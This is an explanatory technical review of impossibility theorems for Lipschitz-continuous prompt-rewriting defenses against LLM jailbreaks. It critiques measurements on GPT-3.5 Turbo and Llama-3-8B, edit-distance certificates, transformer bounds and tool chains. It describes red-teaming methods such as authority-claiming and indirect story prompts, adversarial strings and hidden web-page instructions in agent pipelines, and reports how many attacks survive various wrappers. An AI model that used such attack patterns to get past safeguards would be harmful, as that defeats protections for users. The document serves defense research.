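In this case, K determines how many inputs lead to harmful outputs. For example, a wrapper can stretch a small disk in the middle, a tenth as wide as the full disk, over the whole disk and send everything else in the disk to the edge. This wrapper has K = 10, and only 1% of the unsafe area leads to unsafe outputs. The small disk is the two-dimensional version of the transition strip between two safe regions. Altering safe prompts in a thin ring around the full disk doesn't help either, because the unchanged prompts beyond the ring still surround the disk.

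### Smooth wrappers

The straight projection has a kink at the boundary because it leaves safe prompts unchanged but cancels all movement away from the safe region on the unsafe side. A wrapper without such a kink always lets some strictly unsafe prompts through, however large its Lipschitz constant is.

Suppose f has a nonzero slope at z and D is differentiable there, so that D is almost linear close to z. Half the directions out of z lead into the safe region, where D leaves every prompt unchanged, so the derivative of D is the identity in those directions. Since the derivative is linear and those directions span the whole space, it must be the identity in every direction.

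A prompt at a small distance t from z in the steepest direction has a score of about τ + G · t. D moves the prompt by an amount that shrinks faster than t as t goes to 0, so its score after the defense is still about τ + G · t, which is above τ for small enough t. Neither K nor ℓ appears in this argument, so some unsafe prompts remain unsafe after the defense even when K is above K* and the theorem about steep slopes gives no answer.

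However, the prompts that remain unsafe may be very few and barely above the threshold. For example, take f(x) = x and τ = 0 on the real line, and let D leave negative numbers unchanged, send x to x − x²/w between 0 and w, and send everything beyond w to 0. This wrapper has K = 1 and is differentiable at 0. Only prompts between 0 and w remain unsafe, and their scores after the defense are at most w/4, which is 0.025 when w = 0.1.

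The size of this region depends on how quickly the slope of D can change. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, then D(x) is at least x − Mx²/2 for positive x, so all prompts between 0 and 2/M stay above the threshold. A designer who wants few prompts to stay above it needs a wrapper whose slope changes quickly at the boundary, but the slope itself does not have to be large.

Some networks are too smooth to work as exact wrappers. Operations such as tanh and softmax are analytic, meaning that a power series gives their values near every point, and so is any network built only from such operations. If an analytic map on a connected region of ordinary space leaves even a small part of the region unchanged, it leaves all of it unchanged. An analytic wrapper that returns every safe prompt exactly would therefore return every attack as well. To remove attacks, a wrapper must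 include a non-analytic operation such as ReLU or alter safe prompts slightly.

### Whether a large constant is itself a failure

Bhatt and colleagues give two different accounts of what happens once K reaches K*. In the paper, they write that the bound then becomes too loose to rule out success. On their web page *Defense Dilemma (K∗)*, they describe a large K as a second kind of failure, because the band of prompts around z that the wrapper barely changes widens as K increases. They conclude there that no choice of K avoids both problems.

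The mathematics supports the paper. The wrapper can bring the harm score of x below τ by at most LK · dist(x, z), so a larger K allows a larger drop. If L = 1 and K = 1, all prompts within a distance of 0.1 from z must stay within 0.1 of the threshold score. If K = 5, the bound guarantees this only for prompts within 0.02. The region in which the wrapper provably cannot do much therefore shrinks as K rises. The website appears to treat LK · dist(x, z), which grows with K, as the width of this region.

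The website is also inconsistent on this point. A table on the same page shows the band shrinking as K rises toward K*, then reaching its maximum at K*. In *The Engineering Prescription*, Bhatt and colleagues write that a higher K shrinks both the band and the steep region. That is right for the prompts covered by the bound, but the band as the paper defines it does not depend on K.

In the theorem's condition G > ℓ(K + 1), G is the slope of the harm score and K is the defense's constant, so a steeper defense makes the condition harder to satisfy. A later paper, *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026), instead describes K as the model's constant and G as the defense's. This would wrongly imply that a steeper defense makes it more certain that unsafe prompts survive.

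As with any steep defense, a large K reduces the distance covered by a certificate that uses only the product LK, whether or not K is above K*. The straight projection shows that a wrapper can sometimes avoid this reduction.

### What the proofs cover

Bhatt and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The files contain about 360 theorems. According to *Lean Dependency Graph*, they leave no step unproved and assume only Lean's three standard axioms. The main argument is also short enough to check by hand, so there is no reason to doubt boundary fixation itself.

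Lean did not check the interpretation of the theorems. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a Lean certificate shows that the statement in the file is a theorem, and that a proof of a program's safety concerns a mathematical model of its execution. The paper notes that the Lean version of the defense dilemma uses two arbitrary positive numbers in place of G and ℓ. This version confirms the algebra behind K*, but it does not establish whether a large K should count as a failure.

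The theorems assume that the wrapper is continuous, and how far they apply to real systems depends mostly on that assumption. In *Formal Framework*, Bhatt and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild because a system should treat two almost identical prompts in almost the same way. They also argue that embedding-based rewriting and classifiers with continuous scores are effectively continuous. But a filter that removes a sentence when a classifier's score passes 0.8 is discontinuous at that threshold, even if the score itself is smooth. The paper's introduction gives prompt classifiers as examples of the wrappers it studies, while its list of exceptions includes discrete classifiers and hard blocklists. Actual prompts are also discrete, because they are finite strings of text, and Bhatt and colleagues address that case with a separate argument.

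Several other protections fall outside the theorems because they do not map prompts to prompts. Developers can train the model to respond more safely, which changes f, or redesign its architecture. If no prompt scores above τ after training, the theorems no longer apply, because they assume that an unsafe prompt exists. A system can also refuse a prompt or pass it to a human reviewer instead of rewriting it. Bhatt and colleagues list two further exceptions, thresholds that adapt to the input and combinations of several defenses.

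Filters that inspect the model's output are also exempt, but they have a different limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) studies programs that either block a finished output or let it pass, and assumes that the model can produce every finite string. Under this assumption, a program that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids.

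A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a rule against programs that would ever perform a harmful action when run does not. Deciding that rule for every program would require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. For such a rule, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This trade-off resembles the one between completeness and utility preservation, but it does not involve continuity or a Lipschitz constant. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate, and they show that exact filters remain possible for outputs of limited length.

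## Prompt-rewriting wrappers: measurements on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Bhatt and colleagues compared their theorem about surviving unsafe prompts with harm scores from real language models, chiefly an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They recorded how harmful its responses were across a map of prompt styles. Then, instead of running a working wrapper in front of the model, they calculated what would happen if a defense moved prompts from one place on the map to another.

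### A map of harm scores

The mapping method comes from *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) and places every prompt on a square. The horizontal axis measures how indirect the request is, from a direct question (0) to a metaphor or a hypothetical story (1). The vertical axis measures how strongly it appeals to authority, from no appeal (0) to a claim to be an administrator (1). A language model scores each prompt on both axes. A grid of 25 × 25 cells divides the square, so neighboring cells are about 0.04 apart.

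A search algorithm called MAP-Elites fills the grid, starting from 100 prompts that cover different kinds of harm. It repeatedly picks a prompt from a filled cell, alters it and sends the result to the model under test. Half of the alterations shift the prompt along one of the axes. The others paraphrase it, replace names, append an adversarial string or combine two prompts. Each cell keeps only the most harmful prompt found so far, so the share of unsafe cells is much higher than the share of prompts that would succeed as attacks. On Meta's Llama-3-8B, the search filled 63% of the grid with 15,000 prompts, whereas random prompts filled about 5%.

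Munshi and colleagues had two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score each response from 0 to 1 in ten categories, such as violence, fraud and malware. They used the highest category score as the harm score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the only judge.

The main run used 400 prompts, took about 130 minutes and cost about $15. It filled 82 of the 625 cells, and 66 of these were unsafe at τ = 0.5. The run averaged only about five prompts per filled cell, so a low score may just mean that the search had not yet found a successful attack there.

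### From scores to predictions

Bhatt and colleagues wrote a program that calculates the theorem's quantities from the filled cells. L is the largest ratio of the difference in harm score between two cells to the distance between them. G is the largest such ratio among pairs with one safe and one unsafe cell. K is the largest factor by which the defense increases the distance between two cells. ℓ is the largest ratio of the change in score to the distance moved, among cells that the defense moves.

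The theorem also needs a prompt at the threshold that the defense leaves unchanged. In its place, the program uses an anchor, the cell on the border between safe and unsafe whose score is closest to τ. It then predicts that a cell x will stay unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, anchor).

The theorem gives only a sufficient condition for a cell to stay unsafe, so cells that don't meet it may stay unsafe too. If the defense meets the theorem's assumptions, a cell that becomes safe despite being predicted to stay unsafe would count against the theorem.

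In the main run, L and G were both 23.63. No slope on this grid can be much above 25, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and neighboring cells are 0.04 apart. A slope of 23.63 therefore means that the score changes by almost the whole scale between two neighboring cells. In a smaller trial on the same model, with 9 filled cells, L was only 11.44. The estimate evidently depends on how densely the search has covered the map, and a finer grid could raise it further.

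The anchor's score also suggests a jump. In the theorem, a boundary prompt scores exactly τ, but the anchor's score differs from τ by 0.375. The program predicts that the anchor will stay unsafe, so its score must be 0.875. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarse grid and expect it to disappear on a finer one.

It would vanish only if the harm score were continuous, which is doubtful. Munshi and colleagues list a setting that weights the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probabilities equally. If the harm score is an average of the two, it jumps whenever a vote changes, even if the prompt barely changes. On their map of Llama-3-8B, the lowest score of any unsafe cell was also 0.875. They describe the maps as smooth, but they also found abrupt changes at particular levels of authority. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, small changes to a prompt could switch the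 score between high and low.

If the score jumps past the threshold τ, there may be no prompt that scores exactly τ. In that case, the proof that a defense must leave a boundary prompt unchanged doesn't apply, and nothing prevents a defense from moving the anchor to safety.

### A defense that changes nothing

The first test used a defense that returns every prompt unchanged, with K = 1 and ℓ = 0. The program predicted that 66 cells would stay unsafe, and all 66 did. Two smaller runs, one on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-5 Mini, each gave 7 correct predictions out of 7.

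These results are true by construction. With ℓ = 0, the condition for a predicted cell becomes f(x) > τ, which is also the definition of an unsafe cell, so even a table of random numbers would give perfect agreement.

Every prediction must hold for a defense that leaves the anchor unchanged, because K and ℓ are the largest ratios found among the same cells on which the program tests the prediction. Each cell therefore moves by at most (K + 1) times its distance from the anchor, and its score falls by at most ℓ per unit of movement, so the predicted cells stay unsafe. If the defense moves the anchor, the theorem's argument does not apply and a prediction can fail.

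### Limiting how far a cell can move

The next defenses moved cells toward safety by at most a set number of grid steps. With a limit of 8 steps, they sent each unsafe cell to the nearest safe one.

| Largest move, in grid steps | Measured K | Cells still unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 66 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 55 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 47 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 29 |
| 5 | 8.60 | 3 |
| 8 | 8.60 | 0 |
| 12 | 8.60 | 0 |

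Even a limit of one step allows a K of 3.61. If two neighboring cells each take a diagonal step in opposite directions, they can end up three columns and two rows apart, which is a distance of √13, or 3.61 steps.

For every limit above 0, ℓ was 23.63, the same as L and G. This makes the threshold constant K* equal to 0, and *Defense Dilemma (K∗)* acknowledges that the part of the theorem about surviving unsafe prompts is then vacuous. The program's formula still predicted that one cell, the anchor, would stay above τ, because its distance from itself is zero. This was wrong for all six limits, as the anchor ended up at or below τ each time.

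The theorem does not apply to this sweep because the grid is not connected. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another page of Bhatt and colleagues' website, lists connectedness among the necessary assumptions. The sweep is therefore evidence neither for nor against the theorem. Bhatt and colleagues also do not count these failures as counterexamples, but their reason is that a defense that moves the anchor is not continuous. That reason does not hold here, since every map on a finite set of separate points is continuous.

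Bhatt and colleagues also say the fall from 66 unsafe cells to 0 follows the trade-off in K, but the number sometimes fell while K stayed the same. Raising the limit from 1 to 2 steps made eight more cells safe with K at 3.61, and raising it from 5 to 8 made the last three safe with K at 8.60. The counts probably depend only on how far the unsafe cells are from safe ones. If the defense makes a cell safe whenever a safe cell is within range, 11 of the 66 are within one step of a safe cell, 37 within three, and all within eight.

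The sweep does show how a large K shrinks the certified radius. With L = 23.63 and no defense, a prompt with a harm score of 0 has a certified radius of 0.5/23.63, or about half a grid step. With the K = 8.60 defense, the product rule certifies only about a sixteenth of a step, even though this defense makes every filled cell safe.

### Moving almost sideways

To get an ℓ smaller than L, Bhatt and colleagues built a defense that moves prompts in a direction that hardly changes harm. They first fitted a smooth surface to the 82 scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating values between measured points. The defense then moved each cell at 89.5° to the direction in which harm falls fastest on this surface.

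The measured constants were K = 1.05 and ℓ = 0.86, so ℓ(K + 1) was about 1.77, far below G = 23.6. The program predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and all 3 did. In total, 68 cells were unsafe after the defense, two more than in the original data, although the smoothing may account for the difference. Bhatt and colleagues present this as the first time the theorem has been confirmed on real data by a result that is not true by construction.

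This defense had almost no chance of making prompts safe, regardless of the theorem. For a linear harm score, a defense moving at 89.5° to the direct path toward safety would have to travel about 115 grid steps to lower the score as much as one step along that path, but the grid is only 25 cells wide. By the formula for oblique projections, the defense would need a K of 1/cos 89.5°, or about 115, to bring every unsafe prompt to the threshold.

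The defense also violated the theorem's assumptions. It moved all 82 filled cells, including the 16 that were not unsafe initially, so it did not preserve utility. It also moved the anchor, so the displacement bound behind the prediction no longer holds. For example, a defense that shifts every prompt by the same distance has K = 1 and moves the anchor by that distance, but the bound would not allow the anchor to move. The three correct predictions are therefore compatible with the theorem but do not test it.

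Bhatt and colleagues also report that the bound on how far below τ a defense can push a score held for all 82 cells under each defense. But with L = 23.63 and K of at least 1, the bound is already negative one grid step from the anchor. Harm scores cannot be negative, so none of the cells around the anchor could have violated it.

A more informative test would use a defense that leaves safe prompts unchanged and moves unsafe ones at a moderate angle, such as 60°. It would also need to estimate K and ℓ on one set of prompts and check the predictions on another.

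### Estimates for Llama-3-8B and GPT-5 Mini

The search by Munshi and colleagues filled 394 cells of its map for Llama-3-8B, 370 of them unsafe. Bhatt and colleagues used this map to estimate a G of about 5. They then considered a hypothetical defense that moves each prompt to the nearest safe one, estimated its ℓ at about 1 and assumed K = 1. Since G is greater than ℓ(K + 1), which is about 2, they concluded that some unsafe prompts would survive.

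But by definition, a defense that moves every prompt to the nearest safe one leaves nothing above τ. The estimate of ℓ is probably wrong. The shortest path to a safe prompt crosses the boundary at a right angle, which is the direction in which harm changes fastest, so ℓ should be close to G. With ℓ = 5, ℓ(K + 1) is 10, and the theorem no longer implies that any prompts remain unsafe.

For GPT-5 Mini, the search filled 72% of the grid without finding a score above 0.5. With τ = 0.5 there are no unsafe cells, so the theorems do not apply, as *The Engineering Prescription* points out. But this depends on the threshold. In the smaller run on the same model, Bhatt and colleagues set τ to 0.3, and half of the 14 filled cells were unsafe.

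The ceiling at exactly 0.5 may also come from the scoring formula. If votes and probabilities count equally, a response cannot score above 0.5 unless at least one judge votes it unsafe.

*The Engineering Prescription* suggests that designers can get the same result for other models by choosing a τ below the highest observed score. This should be reversed, because a τ below that score makes at least one prompt unsafe. A τ at or above it removes all observed unsafe prompts, but only by relabeling them as safe.

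### From grid moves to rewritten text

Moving a prompt to another cell on the grid is very different from rewriting it, because the two axes describe only how someone asks, not what they ask for. A direct request for a cake recipe and a direct request for someone's password belong in the same cell if neither appeals to authority. When the simulated defense moves a prompt, the program takes the new score from the map instead of querying the model, so the score belongs to a different prompt, possibly about a different subject.

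Munshi and colleagues tested three actual wrappers on Llama-3-8B. The first was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The second paraphrased prompts, and the third, called a constitutional rewriter, rewrote them according to written principles.

| Wrapper | Measured K | Share of grid filled | Share of filled cells unsafe | Originally unsafe cells that stayed unsafe |
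|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.0% | 93.9% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 21.39 | 52.6% | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| Paraphraser | 22.95 | 50.9% | 89.0% | 70.0% |
| Constitutional rewriter | 13.14 | 18.7% | 91.5% | 27.3% |

Munshi and colleagues emphasize that the share of unsafe cells hardly fell and that the highest harm score stayed near 1. But the constitutional rewriter reduced the number of unsafe cells from 370 to about 107, because the search filled far fewer cells. Some of the unfilled cells may have become safe, and others only harder for the search to reach. The rewriter had the smallest measured K of the three, so a larger K did not go with a stronger defense here.

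The paper attributes the surviving attacks to the theorem and reports no violations of its bound, but the bound was again too weak for any cell to violate. With L = 6.75 and K = 13.14, the bound becomes negative about 0.006 from the safe region, which is a seventh of a grid step.

Munshi and colleagues also redefine G as the smallest amount by which an unsafe cell exceeds τ, which was 0.375, and compare it with ℓ(K + 1). This compares a difference in score with a slope, so the outcome depends on the unit of distance. Measuring distances in grid steps instead of fractions of an axis would divide ℓ by 25 but leave the new G unchanged.

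It is also unclear whether the wrappers meet the theorem's assumptions. Munshi and colleagues call all three continuous, but a perplexity filter that blocks prompts above a cutoff is discontinuous at that cutoff. A paraphraser also does not normally return harmless prompts unchanged. The tests show that many attacks on Llama-3-8B survived these wrappers, but not that a Lipschitz bound was the reason.

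Both teams used only models from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, to test defenses that change prompts. Munshi and colleagues also mapped some newer models without wrappers, in shorter searches of 3,000 prompts. They found an average of 85 unsafe cells for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 146 for Mistral Large 3, with top harm scores of 0.98 and 0.99.

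## Text prompts and chains of tools

The maps of harm scores gave every prompt two coordinates, so distances between prompts were easy to compute. A typed prompt is a string of characters, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two strings. Brau and colleagues define the Lipschitz constant for any inputs and outputs that have a distance, so the designer of a text defense first has to choose a distance for strings.

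### Two distances between texts

Luo and colleagues recommend the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For example, "halt" is 1 away from "salt" and 4 away from "stop". The alternative is to use a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between the lists. Such networks are meant to place texts with similar meanings close together, so "halt" should be near "stop" and far from "salt".

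Suppose a defense replaces the prompt "halt" with "stop" and leaves "salt" unchanged. In edit distance, the inputs "halt" and "salt" are 1 apart and the outputs "stop" and "salt" are 3 apart, so K is at least 3. In an embedding where "halt" is 0.1 from "stop" and 1 from "salt", the outputs are at most 1.1 apart, so a K of 1.1 is enough for this pair.

Other rewrites have a small constant in edit distance and a large one in an embedding. A defense that deletes all periods has K = 1 in edit distance, because one edit to the prompt changes the output by at most one edit. But it turns "Take 1.5 mg" into "Take 15 mg" and leaves "Take one and a half mg" unchanged. If the original prompts are 0.05 apart in the embedding and the outputs are 0.5 apart, K for the embedding distance is at least 10.

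The two distances also give guarantees against different attacks. A certified radius of a few edits covers typing errors but not paraphrases. A single edit can also reverse the meaning of a prompt, as when "do not reply" becomes "do now reply". A radius in an embedding can cover paraphrases, but only those that the embedding network places nearby.

In edit distance, two different texts are at least 1 apart, and texts of up to n characters are at most n apart. Any defense whose inputs and outputs stay within this length therefore has a K of at most n, even a blocklist that switches between passing a prompt on and replacing it. In an embedding, two different texts can be very close together, so the same blocklist can have a very large K.

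### A certificate measured in edits

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes Lipschitz constants for text classifiers with respect to edit distance. The classifier looks up a vector for each character and slides a filter along the sequence. It then sets negative results to zero, adds up the results over the whole text and computes a score for each class.

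Edit distance applies to characters but not to the vectors inside the network. For those, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a distance that charges the length of a vector for inserting or deleting it, and the distance between two vectors for replacing one with the other. The constants of the steps are then easy to bound:

- One edit to the text costs at most the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater.
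- A filter that spans q characters uses each character in q positions, with a different matrix each time. Its constant is at most the sum of the norms of these q matrices.
- The last step contributes the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes.

The product of these bounds, G, limits how much one edit can change the gap between two class scores. This gives

certified radius = margin / G, rounded down to a whole number of edits,

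where the radius is the smallest one over all rival classes. For example, a margin of 2.7 with G = 1 certifies two edits. The factor √2 does not appear because G already bounds the gap between two scores. During training, the researchers divided each layer's output by its constant, which keeps G at 1 or below.

For each dataset, the table shows the version of the classifier that certified the most texts at one edit. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that any certificate could guarantee.

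| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake-News (50 test articles) | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

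The certificate's main advantage is speed. An AG-News text has up to 85,686 variants that differ by one edit. Checking them all took an average of 29 seconds per text, while the certificate took about 0.01 seconds. At two edits, checking every variant took too long to finish. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them.

Holding G to 1 lowers accuracy. On SST-2, ordinary training gave 87.2% accuracy on validation texts, but G was 129 and the classifier certified nothing. With the constraint, accuracy was 66.6% and the classifier certified 7.2% of texts. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. Penalizing a large G during training did not help. With one penalty, accuracy was 81.6% but the classifier certified only 0.1% of texts, and a penalty ten times as strong reduced accuracy to 57.5%.

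An input defense in front of such a classifier divides the certified radius by K. Suppose the defense cuts off every prompt after a fixed number of characters. Inserting one character at the start can push another off the end, so the outputs can be 2 edits apart and K is 2. Even if the cutoff leaves all the AG-News test texts unchanged, the product rule certifies a text against one edit only if the classifier alone certifies it against two. The share of texts certified against one edit therefore falls from 38.8% to 13.9%.

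A radius of two edits is also far too small to stop prompt injection, since a hidden instruction to forward someone's email adds dozens of characters. The method does not yet cover transformers, which usually read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). One edit can change how a text splits into tokens, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that extending the certificate to these models requires a way to bound the Lipschitz constant of this splitting step.

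### What is known about transformers

A transformer's attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of all tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors' inner products. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

An example with one number per token shows why. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, s and −s, and all of the layer's learned weights are 1. The token at 0 has an inner product of 0 with every token, so it attends equally to all three, and its output is 0. If its value rises slightly, it attends more to s and less to −s, and its output rises with a slope of (2s² + 1)/3. This slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be any number, the slope has no upper limit.

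The vectors in a real model are limited in size, so the constant is finite. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that the constant grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so making a prompt four times as long doubles the constant. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that computes the weights from distances instead of inner products. Its constant is finite however large the input vectors are, although their bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens.

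Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained whole language models with a Lipschitz bound. They scaled down the inner products and removed the usual normalization steps. They took a weighted average of the two paths, instead of their sum, where a shortcut bypasses a layer. They also limited the norms of the weight matrices after every training step. The table shows how often models with 145 million parameters correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

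| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 39.4% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10 | 21.2% |

A much smaller model, with 2 million parameters, reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a Lipschitz bound below 2. But on internet text, the only bound small enough to be useful cut accuracy by almost half.

We can learn almost nothing about how the model behaves from a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The bound combines worst cases layer by layer, and Newhouse and colleagues found signs that the model stays far from them. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the model without a bound. Large activations make attention steep, so the true constant may be much smaller than the bound.

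The bound of 10 also cannot distinguish a small attack from a completely different request. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two prompts by the largest change at any one token, so replacing one word can move a prompt as far as replacing all of them. They limit the size of each token's vector to 1, so two prompts of the same length are at most 2 apart.

Bounding a transformer's Lipschitz constant would not guarantee a small K for a defense that uses the transformer to rewrite prompts. The bound covers the scores of possible next tokens, but the defense has to choose one token. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change to the prompt can switch the choice, and everything the model writes afterward depends on that choice. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer had reached certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks by October 2026.

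### Six prompts in a row

The theorem that a continuous wrapper must leave some prompt at the threshold assumes that the space of prompts is connected. The space of typed prompts is not connected under edit distance, because any two different prompts are at least one edit apart.

Suppose there are six prompts, numbered 0 to 5, with neighbors 1 apart. Each prompt's harm score is its number, and τ = 2.5, so 0, 1 and 2 are safe. Let D send i to the smaller of i and 2, so that prompts 0 to 5 become 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2.

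This wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, makes every output safe and never increases a distance, so K = 1. It is also continuous, as is every map on a finite set of separate points. The proof of the theorem fails here because it requires a prompt outside the safe region with safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The nearest candidate is 3, a full step from 2, and no prompt scores exactly 2.5.

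A small K can still rule out a complete defense when the safe prompts are far apart. Suppose the row runs from 0 to 10 and only 0 and 10 are safe. A complete defense that preserves them sends every prompt to 0 or 10, so it must send some prompt to 0 and a neighbor of that prompt to 10. K is therefore at least 10. Similarly, for real text, if the safe texts form two groups at least g edits apart, and the defense leaves both groups unchanged and makes all other texts safe, K must be at least g.

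On a continuous line, some inputs always fall in the transition strip, which is at least g/K long. In a row of separate prompts, the strip can fit between two neighbors and contain no prompts once K reaches g.

### Filling the space between prompts

Bhatt and colleagues expected the objection that real prompts are discrete and offered two replies. One is an interpolation argument, which treats any finite list of prompts with harm scores that includes at least one safe and one unsafe prompt as points in a connected space. The Tietze extension theorem guarantees a continuous harm score on the whole space that agrees with the list, so the continuous theorem applies to this extended score. A related theorem by McShane and Whitney provides an extension with a finite Lipschitz constant, which the results involving L need.

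The web page *From Discrete to Continuous* gives an example with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.50. It concludes that the impossibility result applies to every continuous defense if the test set contains a safe prompt and an unsafe one.

For the six prompts, the simplest extension is the whole line from 0 to 5 with f(x) = x. Any continuous wrapper that leaves all safe points on this line unchanged must indeed leave 2.5 unchanged. But consider the wrapper that

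- leaves everything up to 2.5 unchanged,
- sends x to 5 − x between 2.5 and 3,
- sends everything above 3 to 2.

It has K = 1 and treats the six real prompts exactly as D does. It brings every point on the line below the threshold except 2.5, which does not correspond to any prompt a user can type.

The added points also restrict a wrapper in ways that the real prompts do not. Suppose D sends 3, 4 and 5 to 1 instead of 2. On the six prompts, K is still 1. On the line, however, the wrapper has to leave 2.5 unchanged and drop to 1 at 3, which requires K = 3. Under the continuous theorem, a wrapper with K = 1 cannot lower the score of prompt 3 below 2, but a wrapper defined only on the real prompts can lower it to 1 with the same K.

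The points between prompts matter more for models that accept images or sound, since those inputs vary in very small steps. They can also matter for text if the wrapper is a continuous map on embeddings and typed prompts lie very close to an unchanged point at the threshold. A wrapper with a small K can then push the scores of those prompts only slightly below τ. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also feed it vectors that do not correspond to any text, but that person can remove the wrapper, so its limits hardly matter to them.

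Even then, the prompt may end up safe. For typed text, interpolation proves that a mathematical model of the prompts contains a point at the threshold, but it does not prove that any real prompt stays there.

### A complete defense merges prompts

The other reply is a theorem about finite sets that does not use continuity. Suppose D leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe one. Since D(u) is safe, D leaves it unchanged, so the two different prompts u and D(u) have the same output. A complete wrapper therefore always merges some prompts. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never merges two prompts leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe. In the row of six, prompts 2, 3, 4 and 5 all become 2.

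The discrete theorem is much weaker than the continuous one, although the web page *Discrete Impossibility* describes it as the same impossibility without topology. The continuous theorem rules out a complete wrapper, while the discrete theorem allows one and gives a consequence of using it. A defense is also supposed to merge inputs, since it undoes an attack by giving the attacked input the same output as the clean one. Bhatt and colleagues agree that merging is how the defense works and not a failure.

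The theorem matters in practice for monitoring, because someone who sees only the output 2 cannot tell whether the user sent 2 or 5. A system that looks for attackers must therefore inspect prompts before D changes them, or keep the originals.

According to the same page, a defense with fewer possible outputs than there are attacks must send at least two attacks to the same output. This is true, but sharing an output is harmless if that output is safe.

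### Chains of tools

An AI agent often passes text through several tools, such as a search engine, a program that extracts passages and a model that summarizes them. The Lipschitz constant of the whole chain is at most the product of the stages' constants, so with K = 2 at each stage it is at most 2⁵ = 32 for five stages and 1,024 for ten. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that longer chains are harder to defend.

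As with the layers of a network, the true amplification can be far below this bound. Suppose each odd-numbered stage doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, while each even-numbered stage does the reverse. Every stage has K = 2, but each even-numbered stage undoes the one before it, so five stages together have a constant of 2, while the bound is 32. A stage can also limit the difference directly. If the last tool answers only "yes" or "no", its outputs are at most 3 edits apart, however long the chain is.

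The value of 2 per stage is an assumption, and some tools have much larger constants. Changing one letter in a search query can bring up a completely different page. If the pages are 5,000 characters long and share little text, the search tool's constant in edit distance is in the thousands.

Bhatt and colleagues ran no pipeline experiment, as they note in their list of predictions. A simple one would send pairs of similar prompts through a chain and record the distance between their outputs after each stage. The largest ratio of final output distance to input distance would be a lower bound on the chain's true Lipschitz constant, which could be compared with the upper bound given by the product of the stages' constants.

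Their theorem about unchanged boundary prompts in a chain also requires the whole chain to return safe prompts unchanged. Most tools do not do this, since a search engine, for example, returns pages instead of the query, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the condition fails for arbitrary tools. Where the condition holds and D also preserves safe prompts, the tools must leave safe prompts unchanged too. They can then add amplification only where D's output is still unsafe, so for a complete D, the constant of the whole chain is K, whatever the product is.

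*Pipeline Amplification*, by Bhatt and colleagues, states that a band of prompts near the threshold grows from 1 unit wide for a single stage to 32 units after five stages. This is a mistake, because the region where scores provably stay near the threshold shrinks as the constant grows. Their web page on K* contains the same mistake.

The product weakens certificates, especially for text. A classifier with G = 1 needs a margin of 1 to certify a single edit. If the same classifier sits behind a chain with a bound of 32, it needs a margin of 32, and any smaller margin gives a radius that rounds down to zero.

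Bhatt and colleagues also point out that the product is the same whether the defense runs before or after the tools. The defense's position still affects how well it protects, however. A defense that runs only on the user's prompt misses an instruction hidden in a web page, because the search tool fetches the page later. A defense placed after the search tool can remove the instruction, or it can refuse the whole page, which leaves the later stages nothing to amplify.
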